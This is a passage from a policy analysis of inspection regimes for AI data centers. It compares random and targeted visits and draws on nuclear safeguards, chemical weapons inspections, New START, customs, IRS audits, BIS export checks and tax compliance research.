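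Random visits work best when the operator has already committed to a record. Under a mailbox declaration, the operator of a nuclear plant must report certain deliveries as they arrive, before it knows whether inspectors will come, and keep the material in place for an agreed time. If inspectors do come, they compare the reported figures with the material on site. They might check any delivery, so the operator has a reason to report all of them correctly, even though most will never be checked.

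The same system could work for chips with little change. Baker suggests requiring data centers to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Otherwise, whenever inspectors asked to see a missing chip, the operator could say it had just been shipped.

Twenty-four hours may be too much notice at a data center, though. If 500 chips are missing, an operator needs about 63 eight-chip servers to replace them. Technicians could probably fetch those from a nearby building and install them overnight, but they couldn't replace 10,000 chips that quickly. A day's notice is far too long for checking rules about how chips are used, because an operator can stop a forbidden job in seconds.

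Governments insisted on notice partly because national escorts needed time to arrange access to buildings that they might have no right to enter themselves. In the IAEA's early years, most governments would also have regarded an unannounced visit as a violation of their sovereignty. The agency began with research reactors, went on to cover all declared facilities in a state, and gained wider access only after the discovery of Iraq's undeclared program. Changes that member states could adopt by majority vote came fairly quickly, but those that each legislature had to ratify took years longer, and some states still haven't accepted them. Baker concludes that an AI inspectorate could start with modest powers, provided that the agreement makes them easy to extend.

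### Seals and cameras between visits

Inspectors don't have to measure the same material every month if they can tell that nobody has touched it. They close a container with a tamper-evident seal whose identifier is hard to counterfeit, or they point a camera at it. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the previous measurement still holds. In the store with 200 containers, inspectors could measure their sample once, seal the door, and then check one seal a month instead of measuring 42 containers.

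The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua. That is about eight seals for every field visit. The equipment also needs protection, so inspectors fit the cameras with tamper-indicating devices, authenticate the recordings and test the instruments.

A long loss of access can undo this work. The IAEA estimated that, before the attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, or roughly ten significant quantities. At the end of July 2025, the agency reminded Iran that a check on this material was already overdue under the one-month goal. In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the damaged facilities. The agency had therefore lost "continuity of knowledge" there, meaning that it could no longer connect its last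 count to what was in the buildings (IAEA, 2026). Later that month, Grossi said that inspectors' first aim on a new visit would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

At data centers, seals would suit chips in storage or chips that an operator has agreed to leave idle, but technicians in a working hall keep opening the equipment. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training (one per 50,000 chip-hours), a sealed server with eight chips would have a problem about every nine months, and a sealed rack with 72 chips about once a month. Technicians can fix some of these problems without touching the hardware, but an inspectorate that sealed every rack would still have to replace many seals. Cameras on the doors and loading docks seem more practical. They would probably catch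 a pallet of servers leaving, though perhaps not a few chips in a backpack.

Cameras and seals also can't show what the chips computed. The nuclear comparison is least helpful here, because a forbidden training run leaves nothing in the room to sample. Uranium leaves particles behind, and when inspectors sampled three suspected sites in Iran, they found uranium particles from human activity at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. The traces of a training run are records, such as the hashes and traffic logs described earlier, and they exist only if someone arranged the recording beforehand.

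### Drawing chemical plants by weighted lottery

The OPCW's problem looks more like that of inspecting data centers, because almost all the businesses on its longest list of sites are harmless. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The treaty covers ordinary plants that make organic chemicals for civilian products, since a state could adapt some of these plants to make weapons. The OPCW concentrates on plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that also occur in nerve agents and mustard gas.

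Between April 2000 and December 2007, the OPCW inspected 521 of more than 4,560 of these sites, or 11 percent, according to Sengupta (2018). For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 industry inspections a year, down from 241 before the pandemic, and 130 of the 200 were for these sites. If the number of sites has stayed about the same, inspectors would visit just under 3 percent of them a year, or an average site about once every 35 years.

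With so few visits, it matters a great deal which sites get them. Slides that the OPCW prepared around 2015 show how it scored each site:

score = N<sup>1.5</sup> × M × G × P × A

N is the number of plants at the site that make organic chemicals. M depends on how much they produce, G on what kind of products they make, P on whether those products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and A on whether the site has already been inspected. The factors multiply, so a site that rates twice as high as another on three of them, and the same on the rest, gets eight times the score.

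The OPCW also divided the sites it had not yet inspected into three pools. A fifth of all visits went to sites that inspectors had seen before, so a plant could be inspected again after its first visit. Of the rest, 85 percent went to pool A, 10 percent to pool B and 5 percent to pool C. Pool A presumably held the sites of greatest interest. With today's 130 visits, this would mean 26 return visits, about 88 visits to pool A, ten to pool B and five to pool C.

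Member states have argued about the method for years. Any set of weights moves visits from one country to another, which probably explains much of the dispute. Suppose inspectors divide ten visits a year between a country with 1,000 plants and a country with ten. If each country gets five, a plant in the small country has a 50 percent chance of a visit and a plant in the large one has a 0.5 percent chance. If every plant has the same chance, that chance is about 1 percent, and the small country gets a visit about once in ten years. The convention calls for both a fair geographical spread and attention to what each plant does. It also allows for proposals from member states, on a basis that they were to agree later.

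The OPCW developed a scoring formula in 2000 and modified its selection method in 2007. The OPCW (2011) revised the method again, keeping a single random draw in which several probabilities combine to set each site's chance of selection. Two ambassadors led consultations among the member states (OPCW, 2015). The Director-General introduced the 2011 version as an interim measure, but the OPCW was still reviewing it 12 years later (*Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology*, 2023). An AI chip inspectorate should probably expect a similar argument over how sites are selected, because most AI computing capacity is in the United States and a draw weighted by size would send most visits to American operators.

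The exponent of 1.5 would be a poor choice for data centers. A site with four plants scores 8 on that factor, while four separate sites with one plant each score 4 in total, so splitting a site halves its score. Chemical companies are unlikely to rebuild their works to lower their scores, but an operator planning a distributed training run already wants to spread its chips over several buildings. If the inspectorate weighted sites in proportion to capacity, splitting them would not lower the combined score.

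An inspectorate for AI data centers would have less information for choosing sites than the OPCW does. A chemical plant's equipment limits what it can make, whereas two halls of identical chips can be doing completely different work. The inspectorate would have to weight its random selection by factors such as a site's capacity, its network connections and its owner's record.

A 3 percent chance of a visit is a weak deterrent unless the penalty is very large. If visits found 90 percent of violations, the penalty would have to be about 38 times the gain from a violation to deter it. A government caught making nerve agent might well face consequences on that scale, but a company caught moving some chips to another country might not.

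### Eighteen visits under New START

New START relied on far fewer visits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not ready for use. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* confirms that inspections took place at that rate before the pandemic.

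Inspectors used the visits to check each side's very detailed declaration of where its missiles, launchers and bombers were. Missiles in storage had to carry unique identifiers so that neither side could easily build up a hidden stock. The Russian International Affairs Council puts the number of updates to these declarations at five or six a day on average, or about 2,000 a year.

An inspection team named the base it wanted to see only after it had landed. The host then had to stop moving weapons there and tell the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the host opened its front end so that they could count the warheads.

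Ten of the 18 visits could go to bases with weapons ready for use. Opening ten missiles a year is a tiny sample, but it can expose large-scale cheating. Suppose a state has 500 missiles and has put extra warheads on 50 of them. If the inspectors' choices are effectively random, ten visits have about a 65 percent chance of exposing the violation, and three years of visits have about a 96 percent chance. A single overloaded missile would have a 98 percent chance of escaping notice in any one year, but it would hardly change the balance of forces. Negotiators accept such gaps under the doctrine of adequate verification.

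A detailed declaration makes these few visits more effective. Inspectors can disprove a declaration that gives a number of missiles for every base by finding one base where the number is wrong, whereas disproving a national total requires information about many bases. If each missile also has a unique identifier, inspectors can detect an error as soon as they find a missile that the record places at another base. A state that wanted to lie would have to keep its false record consistent through thousands of updates, without knowing which part inspectors would check next.

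These methods would all transfer well to AI chips. Operators could report the serial number and location of every chip and send an update whenever one moves. Inspectors could wait until they arrive in the area to name the building they want to see. A database can handle the updates, even though there would be far more than six a day.

Long-range missiles are easier to monitor than AI chips, mainly because they are larger. They need silos, submarines or enormous trucks, which satellites can watch. Under two treaties before New START, about 30 monitors lived beside a missile plant and checked outgoing objects large enough to hold a banned missile. New START's negotiators dropped this practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Checking outgoing objects would be harder at a data center, because one person can carry several chips.

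New START's inspections also depended on the United States and Russia both continuing to want them. The two countries agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. The United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* describes how Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, including data exchanges, in February 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, after going without inspections for almost six of its 15 years.

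The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. Visits might have helped settle the question, but without them the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification. The United States apparently didn't reply before the deadline.

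The IAEA, by contrast, kept inspecting through the pandemic. An international agency with its own staff may be harder to shut out than a rival's inspectors, although a war can stop its work too, as in Iran. An AI agreement could at least require cameras and chip logs to keep recording during any pause in inspections, so that inspectors could review what they had missed when they returned.

### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

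Operators and governments have secrets at almost every site worth inspecting. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive things during a visit as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came with.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways for a host state to protect its secrets when another member state demands an inspection of a suspect site there. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, a method inspectors usually use to save time.

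At New START inspections, the host put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count the objects underneath without learning their technical details. Escorts commonly stay with arms-control inspectors throughout a visit, and the host checks the inspectors' instruments or supplies some of its own, which the inspectors may test. By its own account in 1998, the IAEA had had no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970, though its inspectors had visited commercial plants throughout that period.

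Managed access should work well for checking where chips are. The operator could switch off screens, cover the cabling and cooling equipment, and expose only the serial numbers in the sample. The operator couldn't hide the number of chips, even if it is a trade secret, because the inspectors are there to check it. The inspectorate would have to keep that number confidential. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a larger disclosure when they told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

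Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile without learning much about their design. But to check how a chip has been used, they would often need to see the data and weights that its operator wants to protect. The sealed checking facilities described earlier are an attempt to extend managed access to computation.

The rules also have to deal with an operator that hides too much. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council when it can't verify that the state is complying, even without proof of diversion, although in practice it tends to wait for clearer evidence. A data center inspectorate could likewise require an operator that covers a rack to offer some other way of checking it, and record a failed inspection if the operator refuses.

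Companies may still worry that inspections will slow them down while their competitors avoid inspection. Governments negotiating nuclear safeguards raised the same objection, that countries without nuclear weapons would be at a commercial disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states eased that fear by volunteering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. A government that wanted to inspect foreign data centers would probably have to offer to let its own be inspected.

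## Should visits be drawn at random or aimed at suspects?

Suppose 30 of the 300 declared sites in the earlier example are breaking a rule, and the inspectorate's staff have a list of 30 suspects, 12 of which are violators. A visit to a suspect then has a 40 percent chance of reaching a violator, compared with 10 percent for a site drawn at random. Fifteen visits to suspects would reach six violators on average, and 15 random visits would reach one or two.

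Inspectors who visited only suspects would never reach the other 18 violators, which are not on the list. Operators may also work out what keeps them off the list. If staff look mainly at newly founded companies, for example, an operator planning a violation can buy an old one. A random draw has no such pattern to learn. It also lets the inspectorate estimate how common violations are, which it can't do from visits to suspects, because suspects are chosen for being unusual.

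### How customs services choose containers

Customs officers choose between random and targeted inspections every day. An importer declares what the goods are, where they come from and what they are worth, and software gives the declaration a risk score. The score may depend on the importer's record, the country of origin and how the declared price compares with the usual one. According to *GraphFC* (2023), the most common fraud is undervaluation, which reduces duties charged as a percentage of the price. The system it describes predicts the chance that a declaration is false and the revenue at stake, and officers inspect the goods that rank highest.

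In many countries, customs uses the score to assign goods to one of several channels. Goods in the green channel are released at once. In the yellow channel an officer reads the invoices and other papers, and in the red channel officers open the container. Some services add a blue channel, in which the goods leave the port immediately and auditors examine the importer's books later. One audit can cover years of shipments without delaying any of them. Such audits work well for recovering unpaid duty but badly for intercepting drugs, because the drugs are gone by the time the auditors look.

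Trusted-trader schemes sort companies instead of shipments. A company shows customs its accounts and security procedures in advance, and in return it gets fewer inspections and faster release. Officers then have more time for companies they don't know. But trusted status is very useful to a smuggler, so customs services have good reason to keep inspecting some trusted shipments. They can also reserve a share of inspections for goods drawn at random, whatever their risk score. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement directs members to concentrate on high-risk goods but expressly allows random selection.

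A data center inspectorate could copy most of this. It could accept a low-risk operator's report without further checks, ask a second operator for its job logs and chip invoices, and visit a third. An operator that agreed to cameras and network taps could earn trusted status. Audits after the fact would work for missing chips, because invoices and shipping papers survive for years, but they would work for a forbidden training run only if something had recorded it.

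Drawing a share of visits at random helps correct errors in risk scores. Customs learns whether a score was right only for the goods it inspects. Suppose a scoring model correctly puts the violation rate at 5 percent for large data centers but puts it at 1 percent for small ones, where the true rate is 10 percent. If inspectors always go where the score is highest, they will visit only large sites and never discover the error about small ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the insurance claims rated most likely to be fraudulent can keep a model from learning the truth in this way. It proposes drawing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to the model's estimate of the probability of fraud.

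Proportional weights favor suspects too heavily, though, if the aim is to find one hidden violator quickly. Suppose exactly one of 300 sites is in violation, and staff think each of 30 suspects is nine times as likely to be the violator as each of the other 270 sites. The inspectorate draws one site at a time from the full list, so it may draw the same site twice. The table shows the average number of visits before the inspectorate reaches the violator.

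| Weight of a suspect in the draw | If the violator is a suspect | If it is another site | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as other sites | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 9 times | 60 | 540 | 300 |
| 3 times | 120 | 360 | 240 |

Choosing sites with chances proportional to suspicion does no better than ignoring suspicion. The best approach is to make each site's chance of a visit proportional to the square root of the suspicion, so a site that seems nine times as likely to be cheating should get three times the chance of a visit.

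*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* extends earlier work by Press and gives the example of a ship with 5,000 containers, one of which may hold something illegal. If officers can unload the ship first and never miss what they are looking for, they should start with the container most likely to hold it and work down. Data centers are different because an operator that passes an inspection in March can cheat in April. According to the paper, frequent travelers should also face a lower chance of inspection at each crossing, because they pass the inspectors more often. The same would apply to a company that ships chips every week.

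### What tax agencies learn from random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs its random audits separately from its targeted ones. Each year its National Research Program audits a random sample of roughly 15,000 tax returns, though the number has been falling. The program stratifies the sample by income and by the tax credits people claim. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, whereas ordinary audits look at particular issues.

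The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay, which in 2019 it put at $441 billion a year. It also uses them to train the formula that gives each return a risk score. Returns with high scores are more likely to get an ordinary audit, but the results of those audits don't go back into the formula. The random audits can reveal a new kind of evasion even if the current formula gives those returns low scores.

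*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) compared random and targeted selection in simulations using IRS random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could choose 600 tax returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. The IRS had already audited all of them, so the researchers knew what each choice would have found. Every method started with two years of random audits, and results arrived a year late, as they usually do at the IRS.

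| How the method chose returns | Audits that found at least $200 | Total found | Average error in estimated evasion | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 46.9% | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted evasion | 63.5% | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 90% highest predicted, 10% at random | 61.7% | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| All at random, weighted by risk | 61.7% | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

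Targeting audits raised the share that found evasion from 47 to 64 percent. It more than tripled the money found, so much of its advantage came from finding larger evasions. But the resulting estimates of total evasion were off by 16 percent on average. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut that error to 6 percent. It also reduced the money found by about 5 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

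The last method in the table gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection. Because the agency knows each return's chance exactly, it can correct for the uneven draw. A return that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 returns in the estimate. The corrected estimates are right on average but vary more from one run to the next. Henderson and colleagues reduce this variation by giving even low-risk groups a minimum chance of selection.

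The same correction works for data centers. Suppose the inspectorate in the first example draws 15 of its 30 suspects and 15 of the other 270 sites, and finds six violators among the suspects and one among the others. The uncorrected rate is 7 in 30, or 23 percent. But each suspect had a 1 in 2 chance of a visit and each other site had a 1 in 18 chance, so the corrected total is 6 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 30 violators among 300 sites, which gives the true rate of 10 percent.

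The example assumes good luck. If the visits among the 270 sites had found no violator, the estimate would have been 12, and if they had found two, it would have been 48. The IRS can measure evasion well because it has thousands of random audits, but an inspectorate with 15 visits would need several years of visits to estimate well how many sites cheat. It would learn about chips faster, because each visit includes hundreds of random checks.

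Critics say random audits burden honest taxpayers and ignore places where evasion is already known. In the simulation, 53 percent of random audits found less than $200. Inspectors will find nothing on most random visits to data centers, which is a good reason to keep the visits short.

### What two audits found at BIS

BIS aims its end-use checks at shipments and buyers that its analysts consider risky. In 2026 the Commerce Department's internal watchdog published two audits of how well this works.

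The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers China and Hong Kong. American companies made about 9.35 million exports there between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and BIS approved 642 for post-shipment checks, or one in about 14,600. Ninety-nine of the checks stayed open in its computer system past their deadlines. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which involved goods worth $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

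Because of these delays, BIS hadn't added the Chinese companies to its watch list for 13 checks with bad or inconclusive results, and for five it hadn't opened a preliminary investigation. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, because the computer system sends no reminders and supervisors had to look up each check by hand. BIS agreed to both of the audit's recommendations, on monitoring checks and reporting their status to senior officials. It disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

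The other audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), covers exports that might reach Russia or Belarus. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, eight BIS specialists chose targets by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. BIS had a guide to choosing targets, but most of the specialists didn't say whether they used it, and one wasn't familiar with it. None of them did a risk assessment or recorded why they had picked one shipment over another.

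The auditors had also found differing methods in 2020. BIS agreed then to write procedures, but the guides it produced explained only how to enter data.

The specialists' choices led to 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus:

| Fiscal year | Checks | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 | 2 (1.1%) | 29 (16.7%) |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 | 36 (7.2%) | 65 (12.9%) |
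| Both | 676 | 544 | 38 (5.6%) | 94 (13.9%) |

An unfavorable rating means officers found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to someone else. An unverified rating means they couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or wasn't at its address.

The share of all such exports that break the rules is probably lower than 5.6 percent, because specialists picked these shipments for looking suspicious. Among the checked shipments, however, the rate could be higher, since some of the 94 unverified buyers may be violators and officers may have missed violations at buyers they rated favorable. If every unverified buyer were a violator, that rate would be 19.5 percent. The correction that Henderson and colleagues use can't be applied here, because nobody knows what chance each shipment had of being selected. For the same reason, the jump in unfavorable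 results from 1.1 to 7.2 percent could mean that diversion grew, or only that specialists got better at spotting it.

The checks also covered some countries barely or not at all. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) examined exports by four American chipmakers to countries suspected of passing goods on to Russia. Their exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks related to Russian diversion in Armenia and none in Georgia. The subcommittee counts 1,304 such checks worldwide in those two years, while the auditors count 676, so the total depends on who classifies the checks.

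BIS replied to the auditors that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks were "non-favorable", meaning unfavorable or unverified, and that this showed the checks were effective. (The auditors' summary of the reply mistakenly calls all of these unfavorable.) But the Senate subcommittee puts the average for all BIS checks at about 25 percent. To show that its targeting works, BIS would need to compare its targeted checks with checks on shipments drawn at random.

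BIS also objected to comparing its checks with total exports, most of which are outside its jurisdiction or harmless, like farm goods. That seems fair. BIS pointed out that it had only 11 export control officers abroad in the period. It rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target might push staff to rush. The auditors answered that BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks.

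Choosing a small share of checks at random would help settle the argument while diverting few checks from suspects. If BIS drew 5 percent of its current post-shipment checks at random from the shipments it has power to inspect, it would make about 90 random checks a year. If five of them found a violation, BIS could be 95 percent confident that checking every such shipment would find violations in about 2 to 12 percent of them. That range is wide, but it would narrow as each year's results were added, and BIS could compare the random hit rate with the targeted one.

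### When inspectors' own choices work better

The best evidence for trusting inspectors' judgment comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run with the environmental regulator, that doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly. The random inspections found far fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

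The researchers then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator picks plants. In the model, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. An inspection the regulator assigns reduces pollution about three times as much as a random one.

This result is a serious challenge to the case for random visits, because it concerns pollution and not just the number of violators caught. But the random inspections were added to the regulator's usual targeted ones, so the experiment can't show how well random visits would work on their own. The regulator also had experience with the plants. A new inspectorate would know much less about data centers, where a hall doing forbidden work looks like any other.

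Pollution and AI inspections can also have different goals. A regulator that wants less pollution overall can reasonably focus on the worst plants and tolerate small excesses elsewhere. If a rule exists to prevent even one forbidden training run, the inspectorate can't leave half of the sites almost unwatched. For rules on reporting chip movements, where many small breaches add up, the Gujarat result seems a better guide.

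### Using past conduct to get more from each visit

An inspectorate can also target operators by their record, rewarding good compliance with fewer visits. *Regulatory dealing* describes the puzzle that led to this idea. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it found, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. Friesen (2001) sets out this explanation and tries to improve it in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*.

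Harrington's model has two groups of firms. Inspectors rarely visit the first group, and a firm they catch breaking the rules there pays a small fine or none but moves to the second group. Inspectors visit the second group often and fine violators heavily. A firm can return to the first group only if an inspection finds it complying.

Suppose complying with a reporting rule costs a data center operator 5 each month and the largest possible fine is 10. If inspectors treated every site alike, they would have to visit each with a probability of 50 percent a month to make complying worthwhile. Now suppose they visit sites in the first group with probability p<sub>1</sub> = 2 percent and sites in the second with probability p<sub>2</sub> = 20 percent. A site in the second group that passes an inspection has a chance u = 25 percent of returning to the first. Its operator complies if the monthly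 cost is no more than

p<sub>2</sub>K + β × p<sub>2</sub>u × p<sub>2</sub>K / (1 − β(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))

K is the fine, and β is the value today of 1 unit next month, here 0.99. The first term, the expected fine, is 2. The second, the value of a chance to leave the group, is 3.3. Together they come to 5.3, which is more than the 5 that compliance costs, so the operator complies, although the expected fine alone would not be enough. Once back in the first group, it can ignore the rule for about 50 months on average before inspectors catch it again.

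In the long run, 2/7 of the sites are in the second group and complying. With 300 sites, that is about 86 at any time, and the scheme takes about 21 visits a month. If inspectors instead chose 86 sites and visited each with a probability of 50 percent, they would need about 43 visits a month to get the same compliance.

Friesen found a version that needs fewer inspections, in which the agency moves firms into the second group at random and never inspects the first. Firms still have to pass an inspection to leave the second group. With the same numbers, each month the inspectorate would move about 6 percent of the first group and visit 16 percent of the second, for a total of about 14 visits.

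However, operators in the first group break the rule all the time. Friesen shows that dividing operators into two groups saves nothing if the goal is full compliance, because the threat of closer inspection has no effect on a firm that always complies. Harrington's scheme could therefore suit minor rules, such as deadlines for reporting replaced boards, but not a ban on giant training runs. Another criticism is that firms with identical costs end up complying to different degrees, which wastes money and may look unfair.

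In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two such groups, and compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Harrington's explanation also isn't the only one. According to *Regulatory dealing*, an agency may overlook some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An inspectorate might be tempted to make such a bargain with a company that owns 20 data centers, but other operators would want to know why that company's late reports went unpunished.

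### A mix for 30 visits a year

An inspectorate can combine these methods if it pays for deterrence first and aims whatever is left. With a penalty of 200, the 300 sites in the earlier example needed 14 random visits a year, or about 20 if the inspectorate allowed for a gain from cheating 50 percent above its best guess. If it can make 30, it could divide them like this:

| Share | Visits a year | How the inspectorate chooses | Effect |
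|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 12 | Equal-chance draw from all 300 sites | Every site has about a 4% chance |
| Weighted random share | 8 | Extra draw from the 30 large sites | Large sites have about a 30% chance |
| Targeted share | 10 | Staff choose, using tips, risk scores and past violations | Suspects face a higher chance still |

The floor applies to every site, including those of trusted operators, so no score or good record can rule out a visit. The weighted share gives large sites the extra visits they need, because operators gain more by cheating there. If the estimates of gain and penalty are right, these 20 visits are enough to deter operators that nobody suspects, and the other ten can go where staff most expect to find cheating.

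An inspectorate with fewer visits should cut the targeted share before it cuts the floor of random visits. With 15 visits, it would need 14 for the two random draws, which leaves one spare and no margin for error in its estimate of what operators stand to gain. It should still keep the spare visit for a strong tip, such as an engineer's report that 2,000 chips left a building last week, rather than wait for a random draw to select that building.

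The inspectorate can publish the odds of a random visit and keep its targeting criteria secret. Before each targeted visit, staff should record the reason for it, the site's risk score, and the site's chance of being picked at random. BIS's specialists kept no such records, and an inspectorate that lacks them can't tell whether its suspicions are reliable.

Targeting works if targeted visits find violations at a higher rate than random ones, but a small inspectorate may need several years of visits to tell. Suppose targeted visits find a violation 20 percent of the time and random visits 5 percent. After one year, the inspectorate would have about two violations from ten targeted visits and one from 20 random visits. Even if targeting were useless, a result at least that favorable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. After five years, with ten violations from 50 targeted visits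 and five from 100 random ones, that chance would be below 1 percent. If the two rates are still about the same by then, the staff are choosing targets no better than chance would, and the inspectorate should move most of the targeted visits into the random draws.

Past violators belong in the targeted share too. An inspectorate could use Harrington's exit rule and visit them often until they had passed, say, three inspections in a row. It would then return them to the ordinary odds of inspection for a site of their size.

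Inspectors should behave the same way on random and targeted visits and not tell the operator which kind it is getting. If they came only after a tip from an employee, every visit would lead the operator to look for the informant. With 20 random visits a year, an operator can't tell whether an employee reported it or it was drawn at random.

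## Does a higher chance of inspection change behavior?

The deterrence threshold assumes that operators weigh what they could gain by cheating against what they expect to lose, and comply when the expected loss is larger. Economists have tested this idea most thoroughly on taxpayers. Their standard model, published by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo in 1972, treats tax evasion as a choice between a safe investment and a risky one. The tax on declared income is certain, while hidden income usually escapes tax but is taxed at a higher penalty rate if the tax agency finds it.

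In this model, hiding income is profitable on average whenever the detection probability times the penalty rate is less than the tax rate. With a tax rate of 30 percent and a penalty rate of 60 percent, that means any detection probability below 50 percent. If the probability is 1 percent, someone who earns 100 and declares nothing keeps all 100 in 99 cases out of 100 and 40 in the other, while an honest taxpayer always keeps 70. Under the model, even a fairly cautious person would then hide everything.

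Taxpayers in rich countries declare most of what they earn, even though tax agencies audit few returns and fines are too low to make up for the small chance of an audit. If people comply for reasons unrelated to inspection, careful calculations of visit probabilities may be irrelevant.

### Income that somebody else reports

An experiment in Denmark explains much of the puzzle. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest.

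In the audits, Kleven and colleagues found that people hid 37 percent of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment, but just 0.3 percent of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the agency. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so people hid only about 2 percent overall.

A tax agency's computers can compare every employer's report with the worker's return, so a worker who leaves out a salary will almost certainly get caught, even if auditors visit only one taxpayer in a hundred. The audit rate is therefore a poor guide to the probability of detection. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes low evasion in advanced economies more to this kind of information than to any moral reluctance to cheat. Morality may still play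 some part, since the Danes declared 63 percent of their self-reported income, which is more than the simple model predicts.

Inspectors could check a company's declared chips against chipmakers' sales records, much as tax authorities check declared wages against employers' reports. But nobody outside the company routinely reports what its chips computed, so a claim about use is more like a declaration of self-employment income. Rules about how chips are used therefore depend more on inspection than rules about where they are located, and inspectors are also worse at checking use than location.

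### Letters that announce an audit

A year after the Danish audits, the agency randomly chose people in both halves of the sample and sent them letters threatening an audit. Those people declared more self-reported income, and Kleven and colleagues found that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of audit.

In 1995, Minnesota sent letters to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers warning that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. According to *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, recipients with low and middle incomes increased their tax payments compared with a control group. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. Among those who had no self-employment or farm income and paid no estimated tax, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Letters that appealed to fairness and social norms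 had no effect.

High earners' reported income, by contrast, fell sharply compared with the control group's. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) suggests that such people treat an audit as a negotiation. A taxpayer with good advisers may expect to settle with the auditors, and so report a low income at first to leave room to bargain.

AI companies have more in common with these high earners than with a Minnesota farmer. An operator can argue at length over whether the computing spent on reinforcement learning counts toward a limit on training, though not over whether 2,000 chips are in the building. The announcement of a visit may prompt it to prepare that argument instead of complying. A rule that leaves little to interpret makes such arguments harder.

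Companies may also respond less to the exact odds than the Danish taxpayers did. In Uruguay, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues sent audit messages to small and medium-sized firms that pay value-added tax. The messages reduced evasion, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that firms told of a higher audit probability complied no better than firms told of a lower one.

Operators may respond to the general threat of inspection and ignore the exact probability, which is awkward for an inspectorate that plans to announce a 23 percent chance of a visit because the threshold is 22.2 percent. Falling slightly below the threshold would then be less dangerous, but a modest increase in visits might achieve nothing. Large operators would probably learn the true odds over time because inspectors would visit them repeatedly. A small operator might see one visit in 25 years and would have to rely mostly on the announcement.

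### Audits of roads and town halls

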